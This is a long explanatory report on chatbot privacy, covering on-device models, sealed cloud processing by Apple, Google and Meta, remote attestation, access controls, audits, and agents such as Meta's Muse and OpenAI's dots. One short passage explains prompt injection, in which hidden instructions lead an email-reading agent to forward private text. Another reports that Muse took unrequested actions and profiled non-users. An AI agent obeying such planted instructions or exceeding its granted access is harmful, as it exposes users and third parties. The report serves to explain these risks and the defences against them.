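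Encryption protects the data on a lost phone while it is locked. Once the owner unlocks the phone, the assistant needs readable data, which malicious software with enough privileges can also read. Dittmar and colleagues could watch Apple's AI processes exchange data because they had turned off one of macOS's main protections on their test machine. An ordinary app can't watch these exchanges on a properly protected Mac, so the safety of local data depends heavily on the operating system.

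Android separates AICore, the service that runs the model, from most other apps and gives it no direct internet access. AICore's downloads pass through a separate component whose code is public. These restrictions make it harder for AICore to leak text, but an app that requests a summary still has both the original text and the summary, and AICore cannot control what the app does with them.

Agents can also leak data without anyone breaking into the phone. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A local model that can read email and send messages could then forward private text to a stranger. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes limiting the Gemini agent to apps the user has allowed and requiring confirmation before purchases. These limits reduce the damage, but an agent with access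 to the email app can still misuse it.

### What the provider saves and gives up

When a phone answers a request, the provider doesn't have to pay a data centre to process it. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a router that was right 80% of the time cut costs by 59% compared with sending every request to a large cloud model. The user instead pays for the phone that does the processing, and its battery drains faster.

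Running models on the device suits companies that sell devices. Apple's larger local model runs on the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro but not on the iPhone 16, which gives owners of older phones a reason to upgrade. Li reported in August 2026 that Google's Gemini Intelligence features require at least 12 GB of memory and a flagship chip (*Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*). Such requirements leave people with cheaper phones more dependent on the cloud. Local models also suit small app developers, who can add AI features without paying more for servers with each new user.

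Companies whose main product is a large cloud chatbot, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have less to gain. Their best models don't fit on a phone, and putting the weights on customers' devices would make them easier to copy. They would also lose the conversations they use to improve their models and detect abuse, and OpenAI would lose material for personalising ads. They could still save money by moving simple requests onto phones, but Apple and Google control the phones' operating systems.

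Google has both sets of incentives, since it sells phones but also trains on Gemini chats and earns most of its money from advertising. Its products are split the same way, with small tasks handled on the phone and long conversations in the cloud. Selling hardware doesn't guarantee local processing. Amazon sells Echo speakers but withdrew its local voice-processing option in 2025. Even Apple, under the February policy, may store Siri transcripts for up to two years and use them to improve Siri, although it says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' interactions.

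## Cloud processing that the provider cannot read

The largest models don't fit on a phone, so a user who asks one about three weeks of headaches has to send the question to a server. Ordinary encryption protects the question on its way there, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it, and from then on the provider can read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how text can leak even if a provider intends to log nothing. A machine that distributes incoming traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. An administrator backing up a failing server may copy users' data along with everything else. Outsiders cannot check whether either has happened.

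Apple, Google and Meta have each built a system to close this gap. The systems decrypt a request only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that hardware isolates so that the server's operator should not be able to read the data in it. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that it doesn't share with the rest of the machine, and blocks access by the main operating system and administrators. On its own servers, Apple instead locks down the whole machine, with much the same effect.

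### One request, step by step

Suppose the user opens Incognito Chat, a WhatsApp mode that runs Meta's chatbot on such a system, and asks about the headaches. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes the path the question takes.

The phone first has to show that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves only that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. Apple's system has similar single-use tokens, based on a method called blind signatures. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and multiplies m by r^e, where e is part of the server's public key. The server signs the product by raising it to a secret power d, chosen so that d cancels out e:

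(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r (mod N).

The device divides by r and is left with m^d, a valid signature on a token that the server has never seen. When the device presents the token, the server can verify the signature but can't connect the token to the account that requested it. Meta could still track a user by giving them a distinctive key, so an outside network company, Fastly, distributes the same keys to everyone.

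The next step hides the phone's internet address, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The phone encrypts its request so that only Meta's gateway can read it, then sends it to a relay, which Fastly also runs. The relay removes the phone's address and forwards the request to the gateway, which checks the token and picks a server without being able to identify the user. The user has to trust Fastly and Meta not to combine their records. If they did, they would learn who contacted the service and when, but not the question, which the phone hasn't sent yet.

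A relay does not always hide users, even when its operator is honest. The Hacker News (2025) reported that auditors of Google's system found a timing weakness that could unmask users in some conditions, which Google rated as low risk. Meta's relay also may not cover a whole conversation, because some features send encrypted requests straight to the server once the gateway has chosen one. Meta may then see the phone's address. In that case, Meta relies on random assignment and limits on retries to stop anyone from steering a particular user to a compromised machine.

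Before sending the question, the phone checks which software the server is running, a process called remote attestation. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a short fingerprint, or digest, of the basic software. The digest changes if any of that software changes. The basic software then checks the digest of the next layer before loading it, and so on up to the program that handles the chat. The processor then signs a report of the results with a key derived from a secret inside that chip. The report also covers a new public key for this session and a random number that the phone has just sent, which prevents the server from reusing an old report.

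The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key, so it can check that the signature came from a real AMD chip. The app also checks that Cloudflare, another network company, has entered the software's digest in a log that permits additions but no changes. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.

With attestation, users no longer have to take Meta's word for what the server does, but they have to trust several other companies. They must trust that AMD and Nvidia, which makes the chips that run the model, designed their chips soundly and kept their signing keys safe. A chip maker that misused its keys could certify a fake server, and Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats it defends against. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) made a similar point about Google's system, adding that someone could force the manufacturer to share access. Users must also trust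 Cloudflare to keep the log honestly.

The user also has to trust Meta, because Meta wrote both the server software and the app that checks it. The log can show that a server runs recorded software, but someone has to study that software to find out whether it is harmless. Meta gives the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models' weights and standing instructions private.

Once the checks succeed, the phone and the trusted execution environment agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the question with it, so Meta's other machines pass along data they can't read. Several programs may work on the answer, and each attests itself to the next before receiving any text. These programs can send out log entries only of kinds that Meta has approved in advance, so the user also relies on Meta's reviewers not to approve a kind that contains part of a chat.

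Web search is the main exception to this protection. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query, which leaves the protected environment as readable text and goes through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, doesn't link queries to the user's identity, and lets the user see them or turn search off. A query within the limit can still reveal sensitive details, such as the 42-character "headache and nausea for three weeks causes".

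Finally, the environment, which has no permanent storage, encrypts the answer for the phone and deletes the conversation from memory. As a safeguard against mistakes, each Apple server generates a new random key for its disk whenever it restarts and discards the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Users can't watch the deletion happen, so they depend on the people who wrote the code and on outsiders who have looked for errors in it.

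### Apple's five requirements

Apple published its design in 2024 with five requirements, and Meta later adopted four of them under nearly the same names.

1. **Stateless computation.** The system uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits protect the data, and researchers can analyse every component that the protection depends on.
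3. **No privileged runtime access.** Staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't go after one chosen user without attempting to compromise the whole system.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

Apple accepts that a skilled attacker might take over a few servers, so it designed for non-targetability, which means those servers should be useless for spying on a particular person. Each device encrypts its request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it, and the machine that selects the group has no information about who sent the request. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each request goes to a random group of 50. One compromised server could then decrypt about 0.5% of requests. Over 100 requests from the same person, the chance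 that it could decrypt at least one is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The attacker still would not know which request came from that person unless the text identified them.

Verifiable transparency can also come with a delay. Apple promised to publish the software of every production release within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful release could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could study it. The log would still preserve the evidence, and the risk of discovery should deter Apple from deploying such a release.

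### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run some of its most demanding AI tasks in Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell chips isolate the data, and Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts with the right software. Apple also kept its own data centres running, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

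The five requirements stayed the same, but users now depend on more companies. Until then, Apple had designed the chips and controlled the buildings. In the new arrangement, Google controls physical access and other companies make the security hardware. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed. For components that could leak data, attestation must use security hardware from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple devices still reject any software that Apple has not approved, so Google can't substitute its own.

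The two-manufacturer rule is arguably an improvement over Apple's own servers, where Apple's hardware certifies Apple's software. But Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American companies, so the US government could pressure all three.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that didn't bind Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable text to hand over. A demand for physical access to the servers would be a harder test. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview period over the summer.

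### How the three systems compare

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2024, extended to Google Cloud in June 2026 | November 2025 | 2025, Incognito Chat announced in May 2026 |
| Consumer uses | Apple Intelligence tasks too large for the device | Magic Cue and Recorder summaries on Pixel phones | WhatsApp message summaries, writing help, Incognito Chat |
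| Hardware | Apple chips, or Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips |
| Hiding the user | Outside relay, single-use tokens | Outside relay, anonymous tokens | Outside relay for setup, anonymous tokens |
| Open to inspection | All production programs, some source code | Digests at launch, fuller public record in September 2026 | Programs, for eligible researchers |
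| Memory between sessions | None | None at launch, encrypted memory planned | None |

Google's system was the hardest for outsiders to verify when it launched. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that an internal Google service checked each server and gave it a secret key if it passed. Phones accepted servers that could prove they had the key, so they relied partly on Google's checks of its own servers. Google published digests of the programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. In September 2026, it released a tamper-proof public record of its server software, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*.

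### Why this is not ordinary end-to-end encryption

When two people exchange WhatsApp messages, only their phones hold the keys to decrypt them. Meta's servers deliver the messages without decrypting them, so an attacker who takes over a server can't read them. A chatbot can't work this way, because the model that receives the message runs on the provider's server.

Private Processing moves one end of the encryption from a second phone to a sealed part of a machine in a data centre. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call this "operator-blind processing" and consider it the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on a server. But its privacy depends on the server's hardware and code, the chip maker and the relay, while end-to-end encryption between two phones depends on none of these. Researchers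 have broken trusted execution environments several times, in some cases by tampering with the hardware, and a successful attack can expose readable text. In both cases, users also have to trust the app on their own phone.

### What the provider and the user give up

A provider can't train on chats it can't read. Trail of Bits, a security firm, pointed out in an early review, *PCC* (2024), that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it did not use the system for training. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to improve its chatbot with public, licensed and artificial data instead, and with conversations that users choose to report, which sends Meta a readable copy. Meta will probably be slower to learn from these sources how people use the product and where it goes wrong.

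The user loses continuity because an Incognito Chat ends when they leave the app or lock the phone, and the chatbot retains nothing from it, according to Quartz (2026). Even within a session, the server starts over with each question, so the phone must resend the whole conversation. If each exchange is 300 tokens long, the server processes 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 63,000 tokens over 20 exchanges, compared with 6,000 if it could keep its earlier work. The difference grows as conversations get longer, and the provider pays for the extra computing.

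A sealed system could still have a memory. Google plans to store each user's history in an encrypted database whose keys exist only on the user's devices. When the model needs the history, the device would connect to the trusted execution environment, which would decrypt the data, answer the request, add anything new and encrypt the database again. Google presented this as a technical capability, with examples of possible uses, and not as a finished product. It would remove one of the main inconveniences of private cloud processing, but a breach could do more harm, because an attacker might get years of a user's history instead of only the conversations in progress.

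### The objection that an unreadable chat cannot be policed

If no one at the company can read a conversation, staff can't judge whether a threat in it is serious enough to report to the police. A user could describe a planned attack to a sealed chatbot over several weeks without any person learning of it. Christakis and Swire expect law-enforcement agencies to make this argument, citing cases such as the Tumbler Ridge attack.

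Safety checks can still run inside the sealed environment. Developers train the model to refuse some requests and to direct people who mention suicide towards help. According to Christakis and Swire, separate classifiers also check prompts and answers and can block a response, and users who repeatedly try to get around the rules temporarily lose access. Meta's staff don't see the question, the classifier's result or the refusal. The system also hides how much data passes to the classifiers, because the amount might reveal the result.

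This is a good answer to the worry that a sealed chatbot would help someone build a weapon, but a weaker answer to the worry that nobody would warn an intended victim. The classifiers also miss some harmful requests, such as a real plan presented as fiction or a request spread over many messages. They would miss these in an ordinary chatbot too, but its provider could find the failure afterwards and fix it.

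Christakis and Swire add that police have more evidence from other sources than ever before, including location records, device data and cloud backups. That evidence helps once someone is a suspect, but it doesn't give police the first warning. But Tumbler Ridge is a weak example for the objectors, because OpenAI could read the chats and still decided not to alert the police.

As a compromise, a provider could program the sealed environment to send an alert, with the relevant messages, when a classifier detects a serious threat. Attestation would let outsiders verify that the software released nothing else. But real threats are rare, so even an accurate classifier could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose users hold 10 million chats a day, ten of which involve a real plan for violence. If the classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless chats, staff would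 receive messages from about 10,000 harmless chats a day along with the nine real threats. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the plans. Governments might also press the provider to expand the list of reportable subjects.

Preventing the provider from reading chats also changes who can be held responsible. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a provider that carefully monitors its users collects evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. A provider that can't read the chats has much less to disclose. Christakis and Swire argue that accountability would have to shift to the design stage, when the company trains the model to refuse requests and sets the classifiers' thresholds. Meta's log includes a digest for those thresholds, which shows when they change but not what they are.

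### Sealed Mode and how Incognito Chat measures up

Christakis proposed Sealed Mode, a more private kind of chat, in March 2026, two months before Meta announced Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire compare Incognito Chat with each of the proposal's six elements, but they don't claim that the proposal influenced Meta, which had described the underlying system a year earlier.

| Element of Sealed Mode | Incognito Chat |
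|---|---|
| No training on the chats | Met |
| No human review, except in narrow cases with the user's consent | Met, since staff see a chat only if the user reports it |
| Personalisation that stays inside the sealed environment | Stricter, with no personalisation across sessions |
| No advertising signals from the content | Met by implication, though Meta's public documents don't address it |
| Strict limits on retention | Met |
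| Encryption suited to the product | Met, more fully than in any other consumer chatbot the two authors know |

The limits on training, review and advertising all depend on the trusted execution environment. All three would fail if someone broke its security, or if Meta replaced the software with a version that kept copies of the content. A written promise not to use the content for advertising would still apply even then.

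Users also have to choose Incognito Chat by tapping an icon before they start the conversation. In an ordinary chat with Meta AI, Meta can read the messages, and it has confirmed plans to use AI chats to personalise ads (PPC Land, 2026). Someone who types the question about headaches without noticing the icon gets none of the protection described here.

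## Access controls and independent audits

In an ordinary chat with ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI, the provider holds the text in readable form, so the user's privacy depends on which employees and programs can open it. Access controls are the rules and software that determine this. Sealed systems such as Meta's Private Processing need them too, because engineers still maintain the servers and approve new code. Users can't see these controls, so providers hire auditors to examine them.

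### Who inside the company can open a chat

Suppose the user with three weeks of headaches complains that a conversation has disappeared. A support agent may need to look at the account, but a billing engineer or marketing analyst does not. Under role-based access control, the company assigns permissions to jobs instead of individuals, and software checks an employee's role whenever they try to open a record. Access tends to become too broad as people change teams but keep their old permissions and managers grant extra rights to avoid delays, so the company has to keep removing permissions employees don't need.

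Time-limited approval reduces access further. If 200 support agents can open any chat at any time, they have 200 × 8,760, or about 1.75 million, person-hours of access a year. If agents must instead ask a colleague to approve two hours of access to a single account, 3,000 requests a year add up to 6,000 person-hours. The weak point is the emergency route that engineers need during an outage, which can become the usual route if nobody reviews its use.

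Logging every read lets the company trace misuse, though it doesn't prevent it. The log should record who opened which conversation, when and why, and the people who read chats must not be able to edit it. Someone also has to review the log. If a reviewer checks a random 5% of reads, an employee who opens a former partner's chat once has a 95% chance of escaping notice, while one who opens 50 chats has a chance of about 8%. Software that checks every read for a matching support ticket could catch both, unless the employee invents a ticket.

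Programs read far more chats than employees do, so their access needs limits as well. To separate chats from advertising, a company can keep the two kinds of data in different databases with different encryption keys and give the advertising system no permission to query the chats. This separation can still fail if the chat system passes along only a label such as "headache remedies", because the label reveals the sensitive part of the conversation.

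Whether to create such a channel is a business decision. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, while ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot show ads in the chat itself. In early December 2026, the Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity showed no ads. A provider without ads has less reason to connect the two kinds of data, but it could change its policy.

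Private data can also reach staff by accident, for example in the copy of a program's memory that a server may save after a crash. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed Private AI Compute for Google, reported that Google turned off these copies for the programs that handle requests. Google's software also marks any processing that involves user data, and the logging system then removes everything from an error message except the fixed words a programmer wrote. Google acknowledged that this filter could have bugs and said it had automated tests to catch them.

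The same system has two lists of permitted administrator commands. The looser list lets staff repair a machine while the service is loading, and the stricter one applies once the service is running. According to Google's documentation, staff can't use the looser list to reach data in a running service. NCC Group found the lists reasonable but did not examine the software that enforces them.

### What human reviewers see

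Human reviewers need different information for different purposes. A reviewer judging quality typically sees a prompt with one or more answers and scores them against written guidelines. Developers can then use the scores to measure or train the model. This reviewer doesn't need to know whose chat it is, so the provider can remove the account details and run software that deletes names and numbers. The software will miss some. If it removes 98% of identifying details and its misses are independent, a chat with ten such details has about an 18% chance of reaching the reviewer with at least one of them.

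Safety reviewers need to see more than the flagged message. A threat that sets off a filter may be a line from a screenplay, and the reviewer can't tell without reading the messages around it. Earlier warnings on the account may matter too. The provider must be able to connect the reviewer's decision to an account to close that account, but the reviewer doesn't have to see the user's name. The reviewer could decide on a numbered case, and a separate program could apply the decision. A smaller team could look up the user's identity when considering whether to call the police.

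Support staff can ask users for permission before reading their conversations. A user who has requested help can choose which conversation to share, so there is little reason to give staff access to the rest of the history.

Companies can be vague about how much of this reading they do. Before chatbots became common, ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* described a large workforce of content reviewers at WhatsApp, although the company denied moderating content. Facebook published quarterly enforcement figures for Facebook and Instagram, which had some 15,000 moderators, but none for WhatsApp. A chatbot provider could publish the number of conversations its reviewers open each quarter without revealing anything about the users. People could then judge how likely a stranger was to read their conversations.

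### Limiting what an agent can do

Personal agents raise a different access problem, because the user gives a program access to accounts held with other companies. Meta's Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). OpenAI sells similar agents called Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

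Limiting an agent to the permissions of one task means giving it only the data and actions that the task requires, and withdrawing them when the task ends. For the television, the difference could look like this:

| Step | What the task requires | What an agent with broad access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the purchase | Read one receipt | Read the whole mailbox |
| Check the policy | Open a public web page | Browse any site where the user is signed in |
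| Request the refund | Send one message to the shop | Write to anyone in the user's name |
| Receive the money | Nothing further | Spend from a saved card |

An email service usually limits an AI agent's access with a token, a code that specifies what its holder may do and when it expires, so the user doesn't have to hand over a password. But many services offer only coarse choices, such as permission to read all mail. If the agent needs only a receipt, its developer can add a separate program that holds the broad token, finds the receipt and passes only that to the agent. This also reduces the harm from prompt injection, because an agent that has only a receipt can't forward the user's bank statements.

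Always-on agents fit this model badly. A dot can't detect the price cut unless it has already read about the purchase, so it needs access before there is a task to limit that access to. The user's approval restricts only what the dot does with information it has already read. Access could be limited to shopping receipts, for example, but the dot would then miss the scheduling conflicts and rising bills that OpenAI also gives as examples.

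Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, user-written rules and a separate check before the dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do alone, can review its work and can pause it at any time. The dot also starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so an agent booking travel could have access to a user's earlier remark about headaches. These controls are useful, but they mostly apply to whole apps or types of action rather than to single tasks.

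Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps one person's agent apart from another's. In September, *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported that Meta would soon add an option to keep even its own staff out. By default, Meta could train its models on what people did with Muse, but they could opt out. Meta planned to earn money from transaction fees, and the arrangement would not give it the same data for targeted advertising as its other services do.

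Separate machines do little to limit what an agent collects for its own user. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), internal instructions told Muse to map users and their contacts, including people who don't use it. Muse also shared anonymised insights across its system. Someone who emails a Muse user may therefore end up in a profile without their consent, and no setting on the user's account asks for it.

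In November, Meta employees posted that Muse had taken actions nobody asked for. Some feared that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* that Muse reminded one employee to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption can't prevent this, because software with permission to read the screen or notifications can read the decrypted message.

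TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports another complaint about Muse. These individual reports don't show how often Muse does such things. If Muse did mix up users' accounts, the separation between users failed. In the case of the Signal reminder, the agent more likely used access that the user had granted without realising how far it went.

### What each kind of audit can show

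Outsiders can examine a provider's safeguards in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest as evidence of what happens to users' data today.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of procedures | Policies, interviews, a sample of records | Staff followed the written rules in the sample | Bad rules, flaws in the software |
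| Design review | Diagrams, documents, possible attacks | The system would protect data if built as described | Mistakes in the code |
| Source-code review | Code and configuration | The code did what the design required on the review date | Later changes, or different software on the servers |
| Continuous checking of live servers | Attestation reports, public logs, published programs | The servers run the published software now | Undiscovered flaws in that software, attacks on hardware |

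Audit certificates are weak partly because auditors check only a sample of cases. Suppose a company requires approval each time an employee views a chat, and staff ignore the rule in 2% of cases. An auditor who examines 25 cases has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of finding no violation. A larger sample would help, but it wouldn't reveal a program that copies chats without anyone opening them.

Continuous checking ranks highest, but it can't replace a code review. The two work best together, with reviewers studying the code and phones confirming that the servers run that same code.

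### Three audits of sealed systems

Meta hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine Private Processing in 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports Trail of Bits' results, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's. Google also hired NCC Group that year, and NCC Group announced that review in November in its *Public Report* (2025).

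| | Trail of Bits on Meta | NCC Group on Meta | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Private Processing for WhatsApp | WhatsApp's message summaries, which use Private Processing | Private AI Compute |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days | 100 person-days |
| Method | 2 weeks on design, 6 on infrastructure, 4 on code | Mostly source code, some tests in development environments | Architecture, then code and settings of selected parts |
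| Main result | 28 issues, 8 of high severity | 21 findings | Timing weakness in the relay, several lesser flaws |
| Repairs | 16 complete, 4 partial, 8 left | 16 complete, 1 outstanding, 4 accepted as risks | In progress when the summary appeared |
| Not examined | Relay, outside log, chip makers' software, physical attacks | Relay, outside log, chip makers' services | AMD's underlying platform, phone apps |

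Trail of Bits assumed that the attacker might be a Meta insider with physical access to the servers, which is the right test for a system meant to keep Meta from reading user data. Its consultants had the source code and could run tests on deployed machines. They found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. Meta fully fixed six of the eight high-severity issues and partly fixed the other two. It left eight other issues unfixed, all of them low severity or informational.

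NCC Group and Trail of Bits both found that Meta's own servers supplied the keys that phones used to hide their identity from Meta. Fastly has since taken over that task. Both firms also found that an attacker could have kept using old server software with known flaws. According to heise's *Writing Help*, only NCC Group found unnecessary network connections through which a compromised machine could have sent out data. Only Trail of Bits found that the system did not check Nvidia's AI chips at all. Since each of these experienced teams reported serious problems that the other didn't, a third team would probably have found more.

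The timing weakness in Google's system concerned the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Someone who can see when each phone contacts the relay and when each request reaches Google's servers might be able to link a request to a phone. If only one phone contacts the relay just before a request arrives, the request probably came from that phone, but the match is much harder if a thousand phones make contact in the same second. NCC Group rated the weakness as difficult to exploit, and Google replied that its large number of simultaneous users already hid them. That protection would be weaker when few people were using the system, so NCC Group recommended further measures to obscure the timing.

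NCC Group needed Google's help with some of its checks on the company. Its auditors lacked permission to use Google's internal systems, so Google shared a screen, made three programs crash and showed that none of them saved its memory. The auditors could not confirm that these were the only programs to handle readable user data. They concluded that the design protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose users' data. They knew of no commercially reasonable way to remove that power.

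### How one flaw worked

The code-injection flaw in Meta's Private Processing shows why reviewers read the code as well as the diagrams. The system takes a digest of its software at startup, and the user's phone checks that digest before sending a message. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the system loaded a configuration file after taking the digest, so the phone's check didn't cover that file.

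The file contained operating system settings and could include LD_PRELOAD, which makes a computer load extra code before it starts a program. A malicious Meta employee could have used this setting to load code that copied every message to another server. The phone would not have detected the change, because the approved software would still have been there with the correct digest.

Meta changed the system to accept only settings made up of letters, numbers and a few safe symbols, and to reject LD_PRELOAD and similar settings by name. This closes the route that Trail of Bits found. However, a list of forbidden settings blocks only those its author knew were dangerous. Trail of Bits advises developers to include every piece of data in the digest or treat it as hostile.

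Another fix added a random number from the phone to each attestation report. Before that, an attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

### The log that appeared not to update

Meta keeps changing its software, so an audit from 2025 is weak evidence about the code that runs in 2026. The log that Cloudflare hosts is meant to fill this gap by letting outsiders see when Meta adds a new version. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon reported that the log seemed not to be updating (TechRepublic, *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, 2026).

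Secorizon examined 40 of the log's namespaces, which are sections for different kinds of entry. One, for example, is for the basic software of the program that coordinates the models, according to PPC Land. An epoch is a version of a log at a particular moment, as Cloudflare explains for a related WhatsApp log, and new entries should produce new epochs. Thirty of the namespaces were still at their initial epoch, and the other ten had never started.

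Secorizon's observation casts doubt on whether outsiders could check Meta's servers at that time. It doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, since the log only records software and the encryption works without the log. The explanation may be harmless if Meta didn't change the software in those sections or recorded the changes somewhere else. It would be worrying if Meta had installed new software and phones had accepted it without a public record. The observation doesn't show which of these happened.

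TechRepublic's August account includes no reply from Meta. A month later, Meta described a version of Private Processing for its AI glasses in which a publicly witnessed log records every production image, according to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta's description covers how the newer system should work but does not explain what Secorizon saw.

Trail of Bits had found three flaws in the log that would have kept researchers from listing all the software that handled user data, and Meta fixed them. It had also urged Meta to support public tools that would automatically collect, check and archive the entries. With such tools, someone might have noticed a stalled log within days.

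Outsiders also can't rebuild Meta's server software to check it. When a build is reproducible, anyone can compile the published source code into an identical program with the same digest. They can then read the source knowing that it matches what the servers run. Meta's builds were not reproducible, so researchers had to study the finished programs, which is slower and makes hidden behaviour easier to miss. Trail of Bits rated this as one of its eight high-severity issues.

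### The assessments of Facebook

The weakness of auditing procedures became obvious at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). Facebook had settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it deceived users about privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, required it to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to do the assessments.

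The assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it but were friends of someone who had. The public learned the scale of this in 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

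The form of the assessment helps to explain the failure. Facebook's management described its controls and said they worked, and the assessor looked for evidence to support that claim. An assessor can use this method to confirm that a company forbids developers from passing on data and has a procedure for violations. Finding out what thousands of developers did with the data would have been a different and much larger job. The public version was also heavily redacted, so outsiders couldn't see how thorough the tests had been.

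In 2019, the FTC issued a new order that required assessors to gather facts and test samples themselves instead of relying mainly on what management told them.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

Facebook paid for its assessments, and Meta and Google paid for the reviews of their sealed systems. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient, although a security firm also needs a reputation for finding flaws. The reports on Meta don't look lenient. Payment probably affects which questions the auditor gets to ask more than it affects how lenient the auditor is.

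Google excluded the AMD platform from NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute, even though several of the system's servers depend on that platform for isolation. Google may have had a good reason, since AMD makes the platform and examining it properly would be a large project of its own. But users who hear that auditors approved Private AI Compute may not realise that the auditors assumed the AMD platform was secure.

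A company can also narrow the scope of its audits over time. Cloudflare arranged an outside examination of 1.1.1.1, its public service for looking up internet addresses, in 2020 and again later. The first examination covered everything Cloudflare had said about how it would handle the data, including anonymised logs. Cloudflare then found new uses for the logs, and the later examination covered only its privacy commitments. Cloudflare itself decided what the auditor would no longer check, though it disclosed the change.

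A regulator can decide what gets audited instead of leaving that choice to the company. Brazil's data protection authority ordered WhatsApp to audit its data sharing with Meta, according to MLex's *WhatsApp ordered in Brazil to audit data sharing with Meta, boost transparency*. This matters because few companies would volunteer to have outsiders examine the data flows that earn them money.

Control over publication may matter most. Trail of Bits gave Meta a full draft in March 2025, and the final version is dated late August. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, and Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes in April and May. The full reports on Meta by Trail of Bits and NCC Group are public and describe the individual flaws. For Google, NCC Group wrote private reports and spent 15 of its 100 person-days preparing and reviewing a public summary,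 which includes a section with Google's response.

If companies decide which of their audits to publish, the public will mostly see the positive ones. A company that receives a damning report can fix the problems and commission another, or cancel the product and say nothing. Even if each published report is accurate, together they may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

Anyone can examine public logs and publish the result without the company's permission, but nobody has to, and the work is tedious. Meta pays researchers who report security flaws, and Google has said it will extend its own rewards to Private AI Compute. These programs don't pay people who check a log every day and find nothing wrong.

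## Three views on what makes companies protect privacy

People disagree about what would make companies adopt sealed servers, short data retention and outside audits despite the cost. Some expect customers to reward privacy enough that companies will protect it out of commercial interest. Others think only binding law will make companies act. A third group thinks voluntary promises can work if they are precise, outsiders can check them, and companies have reason to fear legal consequences for breaking them.

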